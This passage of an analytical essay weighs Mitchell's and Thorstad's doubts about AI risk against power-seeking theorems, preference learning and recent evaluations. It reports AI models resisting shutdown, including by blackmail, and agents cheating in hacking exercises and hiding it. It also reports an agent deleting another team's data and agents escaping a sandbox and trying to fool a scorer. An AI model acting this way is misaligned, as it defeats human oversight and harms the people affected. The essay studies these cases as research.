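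This is a good answer to LeCun, because nothing in the proof resembles a drive to dominate. But the proof concerns optimal policies in simple environments, and real systems are rarely optimal. It also counts reward functions without accounting for which ones developers are likely to produce, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. Their claim that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the mathematics to a wider class of decision-makers, but according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the extended result still describes tendencies across many possible goals, not any particular agent. Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimize reward.

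Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training. They assume that an agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards, and prove that it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad explains that the proof treats all goals that fit the training equally well as equally likely. For every goal that favors shutdown, there is another that swaps the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep revisiting. If there are many such states, the goals that favor staying on far outnumber the rest.

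Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. He argues that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also know not to steal an unattended albino snake. He is right that today's models learn general concepts and apply them to new cases, so counting the goals that fit the training data is a poor way to predict behavior. But that doesn't show that models will generalize well about shutdown. Thorstad agrees that training might include too few shutdown requests, but points out that this is a separate worry, which the theorem doesn't support.

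### How much power, and at what price?

Thorstad argues more broadly in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the fact that power is useful for many goals doesn't mean many agents will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks the argument for existential risk needs the claim about permanent disempowerment, and that none of the leading defenses establishes it.

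Thorstad has two good objections to Turner's theorem. The first is that we learn little about what someone will do by counting the ways their values could be rearranged. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, there would be many more ways to rearrange his values so that he preferred a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. For his second objection, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states he calls Dreamland. A machine that enters can never leave and spends its time counting sheep. The theorem's reasoning implies that most reward functions would favor going to Dreamland once it was big enough. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting options is a bad way to predict what intelligent machines will do.

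Thorstad's evidence about real models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can give the right answer, but an agent may not do what it says it would.

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) makes a complaint close to Mitchell's, that theorists imagine machines wise enough to take over the world yet too foolish to respond to reasons against doing so. The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems assume too much, so he starts again with an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose goals are completely unknown. He measures its power by the range of probabilities it can give to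 different outcomes. If one option allows everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If an option widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually gives an agent more power, because an agent that survives can always do nothing and get the same result as if it hadn't.

Tarsney acknowledges that this may predict little. Many options give different kinds of power, and there is no general way to rank them. An agent that likes nearly every outcome wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make its few favorites more likely. One agent's power also need not reduce another's. If friends ordering pizza will accept whatever any one of them suggests, each has complete power over the toppings. Near-absolute power, however, would attract almost any agent of this kind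 unless getting it meant giving up a great deal or the agent was already doing very well. The thesis therefore predicts most about a machine with a good chance of taking over, and much less about one with many rivals.

Tarsney successfully defends the claim that power is attractive, but doesn't try to show that real systems will have anything like randomly chosen goals. Thorstad is still right in his central complaint that we can't use mathematics about all possible goals to predict which ones training will produce. But he also asks for more than the risk argument needs. He wants proof that a wide range of agents would probably go as far as disempowering humanity, while Joe Carlsmith, the researcher whose version of the argument he quotes, claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence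 would be more than enough to worry about, but estimating that chance takes evidence about actual systems.

### Blackmail and math problems

Anthropic's 2025 report on its Claude 4 models included an experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail. As Thorstad describes it, the model could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

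Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a less dramatic test, which Thorstad considers the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time.

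Thorstad says that nothing terrible depended on the shutdown, that this was a single study of a single task, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The last point is true only of the tests in which the researchers told the models to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted nearly every time, much like the agent in the switch example, which had a task and no reason to value obedience.

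Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when told exactly how to comply. The models also stopped when told they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted harder on learning this. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the result suggests they were mostly trying to finish their assignment.

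### Does it matter whether the motive is real?

Mitchell gave her own explanation of such behavior in "Why AI chatbots lie to us," a 2025 column in *Science*. She argued that language models learn to play roles from human writing, and that further training on people's ratings rewards them for answers people like. She made a similar argument in "Magical Thinking on AI," a reply to the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman.

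Role-play is a plausible explanation for the blackmail. The secret affair and five o'clock deadline resemble the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers could reproduce what usually happens next. Role-play is less convincing for the math problems, which don't resemble any familiar story about a machine trying to survive, and a simple tendency to complete the task explains more of the behavior there.

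Experiments could help separate these possibilities. If a model is imitating a character, its resistance should weaken when researchers describe the same situation in dull language, without the dramatic details. If it resists in order to finish a task, it should stop resisting when another system will finish the task just as well. If it values its own survival, it should keep resisting in both cases, try other methods when the first one fails, and accept a worse result on the task to stay on. Examining the models' internal workings might also help, but *The Veto Variable* calls it an open question whether the most advanced ones represent shutdown as a bad outcome at all.

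A supervisor whose secret an AI agent emails to the whole company is harmed whether the agent was playing a part or had a survival motive. The distinction matters more for predicting when harm will occur and preventing it. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that has misjudged which order takes priority, but they wouldn't reliably stop one that had its own reasons to stay on and could detect when people were watching. Mitchell's explanation therefore gives some reason to doubt that current models have a survival motive, but little reason to think they are safe.

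## Must alignment wait for machines that grasp human concepts, or for a theory of intelligence?

In her Quanta Magazine column, Mitchell argues that alignment must wait for machines that grasp humanlike concepts and for a scientific theory of intelligence. Her claim about concepts is easier to check, because the machines have changed so much since 2022.

Her example is truthfulness. People surely want AI systems to be truthful, she writes, but they also want an assistant to hold back sometimes, to protect someone's privacy, avoid an insult or keep somebody safe. Nobody could list all the exceptions. If a man asks an assistant where his former wife has moved, the right answer depends on who he is and why he is asking, and an assistant that followed only a rule against false statements might tell him.

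Cases like this are behind her doubts about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which she says many alignment researchers consider the most promising way forward.

### Watching, comparing and asking

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behavior that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backward from a record of what a person does in each situation. It searches for a reward function that would make this behavior a good choice, on the assumption that the person is acting more or less sensibly. Engineers can then train a machine on that function.

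A man who takes a longer route to work past a bakery may like pastry or dislike the main road. A machine inferring his preferences would have to watch him when the bakery is shut to find out which. His choice also fits a function that gives every outcome the same score, since no route is then better than any other, so engineers need extra assumptions to rule that function out. They also have to allow for mistakes, because a machine that assumed a bad chess player was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. Mitchell's complaint that people act against their own values is therefore a serious one for this kind of inference.

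She gives a robot that learned to do backflips as an example of IRL, but the experiment used a different method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that IRL needs somebody to demonstrate the task, which is hard when the robot's body is nothing like a person's. They asked people to compare video clips instead. Three processes ran at the same time:

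1. The robot tried things out, and a learning algorithm adjusted its behavior to earn more of the reward that a separate neural network predicted.
2. The software picked two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long. A person chose the better one, called them equally good or said they couldn't be compared.
3. The software adjusted the reward-predicting network to fit the person's choices so far.

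If *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the total predicted rewards in clips A and B, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e<sup>*R*<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*R*<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>*R*<sub>B</sub></sup>)

Equal totals give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Chess ratings work similarly. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the prediction never rises above 95%, however large the lead.

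A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. On eight standard robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

Mitchell's mistake is small. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that both methods try to recover a hidden reward function, one from what people do and the other from what they prefer. But the difference matters for her argument, because someone comparing clips only has to recognize good behavior, not demonstrate it. Most people can say which of two replies is kinder, even though hardly anyone can define kindness. Mitchell quotes the writer Brian Christian, who could imagine replacing "backflip" with "helpfulness" or "kindness," and she thinks he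 underestimates the challenge. Two weeks before her column appeared, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly on people's comparisons of answers.

Russell's preferred model, the assistance game, goes further. A person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The machine can watch, ask or wait to be corrected, and the person can deliberately teach it. Suppose the machine is considering a plan that is worth 10 if the person likes it and minus 20 if the person hates it. If the machine thinks there is an 80% chance the person will like the plan, going ahead is worth 4 on average. Asking first subtracts 1 for bothering the person, but lets the machine drop a plan the person would hate, so it is worth 7, and the machine asks. At 99%, going ahead is worth 9.7 and asking only 8.9, so the machine doesn't ask. The scheme therefore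 depends on the machine being unsure when it should be.

The forum reader who credited Mitchell with a decent grasp of the problem couldn't see why she thought IRL had so many supporters, and guessed that she had confused it with cooperative IRL, also called an assistance game. That seems likely, though the reader offered no evidence about what researchers favored. Christiano and colleagues add to the confusion by saying that their method could count as a special case of cooperative IRL in which the person may only state preferences.

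Comparisons have their own weaknesses, which give Mitchell's doubts some support. With human feedback, the system never learned to beat the first level of the video game Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing and hard for people to judge. In another test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The system that played Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies, because the reward network had captured only part of what made play good.

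### Whose preferences?

Mitchell also says it is unclear whose values machines should learn. Russell has answered this objection, though he was replying to Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, and not to her. Gardels had argued in an essay that no single set of values suits all peoples, and he prints Russell's reply in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell said that nobody he knew in alignment thought otherwise. He called "putting in values" "exactly the mistake I am saying we should avoid," because getting them right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic.

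Russell uses "value" as economists do, to mean how much someone wants anything "from pizza to paradise," and he would rather talk about preferences. He proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and treat their predictions as uncertain. A machine could keep a separate model for each of the world's billions of people. He doesn't expect machines to resolve moral dilemmas. He says these have good arguments on both sides, and a machine could get most dilemmas wrong without endangering humanity.

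This is a good answer to anyone who imagines engineers typing in a moral code, but it works less well when people's preferences conflict. Russell suggests that a machine could add up everyone's utility, and he says that somebody has to make such tradeoffs, whether it is an AI, the United Nations or God. But adding up utilities is itself a disputed moral view. Russell then says that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious belief that requires killing them, "every time." A sum of preferences wouldn't guarantee that, since the preferences of enough believers could outweigh those of one victim. Mitchell's question therefore still applies to how preferences should be combined, although people don't have to settle it to agree that a machine shouldn't kill everyone.

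### The concepts arrived early

In 2022 Mitchell wrote that AI's most important open problem was getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts. Less than a year later, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 already gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what he intended rather than what he literally asked. Barnett was criticizing MIRI, but his evidence also bears on Mitchell's claim.

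Barnett separates two problems. One is to build something that can tell people how good or bad any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. The other is to make a machine care about the answer. He thinks MIRI used to regard both as hard, and that GPT-4 showed the first to be easier than expected. He didn't expect AI systems of the near future to fail like the genie and the broom in two stories told by MIRI researchers. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story, someone wishes for his mother to be far from the center of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In the story Nate Soares told, Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron.

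Soares replied that people had always expected an advanced AI to work out what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care." Barnett agrees that GPT-4 may not care, but argues that it *tells* people which outcomes are bad, whereas a machine that only understood human values could lie or stay silent.

He seems to be at least partly right about the history. Rob Bensinger of MIRI admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to command language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone's remark that controlling the earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." So Mitchell and the people she criticizes made much the same mistake of expecting understanding to come late.

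It is less clear whether Barnett is right about the future. He imagines people using a later model's judgments as a "human value function," and thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human accuracy. But a powerful system searching for whatever plan that model rated highest would tend to find the model's mistakes, as the Pong player did. The model could be right about nearly everything people ask it and still be wrong about the strange plan the search selects.

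Mitchell could also deny that these models have concepts at all. In a 2021 paper, she warns against "wishful mnemonics," names that make a program sound as if it does what people do. A system that scores well on a "question-answering" test may not be able to answer questions in general, and the same would be true of a test of moral reasoning. The warning is fair, and Barnett relied more on everyday experience with GPT-4 than on controlled tests. But for many practical purposes, it is enough that a model treats the former husband's question differently from a postman's.

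Developers now rely on this ability. Anthropic trains its models on a written "constitution," and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" that describes how its models should behave. In the original version of Anthropic's method, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then compares answers as human judges would. This works only if the model can already make reasonable sense of words like "harmful." Mitchell was right that something like concepts had to come first, but models acquired them by predicting enormous amounts of text, without the new science of concepts she seemed to expect.

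### Knowing the rule and breaking it

A machine that knows what people want may still not do it, as Steven Byrnes argued with the example of a sociopath. Tests in which AI agents cheat now provide plenty of evidence of this.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined agents doing cybersecurity exercises that required breaking into a practice system. Cheating meant going outside the scope of the exercise or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models cheated without being prompted to, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized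 the rules but made exceptions for itself.

Clearer instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated *more* after a warning. The models also changed their methods, searching the web less and probing the test's own systems more. This looks more like an effort to get around the rule than a failure to understand it.

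In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures for more ordinary tasks. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

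Gray Swan's figures don't measure what the agents knew, and some of the cheating may have been bad judgment. But Grok 4.7 cheated more than sixty times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. A gap that large is hard to attribute to understanding alone, so much of it must come from something else, probably how the developers trained the models. This supports Soares, since understanding clearly isn't enough. It should also make pessimists less certain, because at least one developer has brought cheating on these tasks down to a very low rate.

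Training can also make a model's behavior worse. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, mentions research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. In her column, Mitchell moves from grasping ethical concepts to learning values but says little about what would make a machine act on them.

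### Should the work wait for a theory?

Mitchell also claims that nobody can define or solve the alignment problem without a theory of intelligence. AISI's definition of cheating is a small counterexample. It covers only part of the alignment problem, but people don't need to agree on what intelligence is to apply it, argue about it or use it to train models not to cheat.

Mitchell's demand for a theory of intelligence strengthens Russell's argument for starting early, which she quotes at the end of her column. Suppose superintelligence is 60 years away and solving alignment would take 40. Researchers could then safely wait 20 years. But if they first need a theory of intelligence, and that takes 30 years, they should have started 10 years ago.

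The backflip experiment suggests that Mitchell would be wrong to reply, as she might, that work done before the theory exists is wasted. Christiano and colleagues presented their method as a step toward addressing worries raised by Bostrom and Russell, and within a few years developers were using the same basic idea to train chatbots.

In a 2023 debate, by Byrnes's account, Mitchell ruled out an existential risk from AI in the foreseeable future without saying how long that was. Byrnes didn't think anyone should be 99% sure that a given kind of AI is more than 30 years away, since 30 years earlier deep learning had been obscure and people had boasted of computers with 8 megabytes of memory. He shared her view that language models were a dead end, but he pointed out that other researchers were working on what she considered missing, such as embodiment and social interaction. He also argued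 that 30 years is not long, since governments plan for the climate of 2100, and if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat.

He also thought Mitchell wanted evidence that nobody could have, a mathematical risk model that existing data had already confirmed. Suppose astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships coming closer each year. No confirmed model would give the chance that the aliens meant to wipe us out, yet it would be absurd to call that chance negligible. Mitchell could fairly answer that nobody has seen anything like the fleet in the case of AI. The example shows that the lack of a model is no evidence of safety, but it can't show that the danger is large.

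### "Many decades, if not centuries"

In the forum discussion of Mitchell's 2021 paper, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wished that skeptics like her would make numerical forecasts. He couldn't tell whether she expected advanced AI sooner or later than published estimates did. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, replied that she sometimes spoke of a century or more. In March 2023 he added that one of her tweets looked like "vague backtracking." Alignment researchers have heard similar complaints about their own reluctance to make testable predictions, so numerical forecasts from both sides would be useful.

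Mitchell made her clearest forecast in the 2019 op-ed, where she wrote that generally intelligent AI, if anyone ever created it, would take "many decades, if not centuries." She said the best machines at the time were far below humans in all but fairly narrow domains such as chess and Go. Seven years later, the same kind of system can write software, hold a conversation, do advanced mathematics and break into computers. In July 2026, Faisal reports, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer.

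These events don't strictly refute her. She can still say that such systems lack general intelligence, and "many decades" have not passed. But her description of what machines could do went out of date within a few years, and the op-ed gives readers little reason to expect that. A wait of "centuries" now looks very unlikely. If she had given a probability for each decade, as Muehlhauser wanted, readers could judge how wrong she was.

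### What nobody can yet promise

The best case for Mitchell's view is that researchers can measure misbehavior without a theory, but can't say what the measurements mean for situations they haven't tested. Even measuring it is difficult. AISI used a language model to look for cheating in the records of the agents' work, and treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of the exercises that models passed under ordinary instructions, whereas an earlier American government audit found it in 0.3% of the records from a similar set of exercises. The two audits counted different things, but a gap that wide shows that the rate depends heavily on where auditors look. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's tests.

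Even if the figure of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra is exactly right, nobody can calculate from it how often the model would cheat on a month-long job, or when it was sure that no one would check, or how often a much more capable successor would cheat. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it because they have a theory of how steel behaves under loads. No comparable theory exists for trained networks. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm, even if they cheat no more often.

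People can find a cure without knowing why it works, but then they may not notice when a change makes it fail. The Royal Navy largely got rid of scurvy with lemon juice more than a century before anyone identified vitamin C. In the 19th century it switched to limes, which contain much less of the vitamin. Steamships had made voyages shorter, so few people noticed the problem until scurvy returned on polar expeditions. Comparisons and written principles may be like the lemon juice. They work on today's models, but nobody knows exactly which change in the models or their circumstances would stop them from working.

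This argument calls for a narrower theory than the one Mitchell has in mind. Researchers would need to know how training shapes what a network does in situations unlike those it was trained on, and they might learn this without first explaining human culture or the sense of self. If Mitchell is right that a machine's goals develop from its upbringing, researchers need a theory of that upbringing, which they don't yet have.
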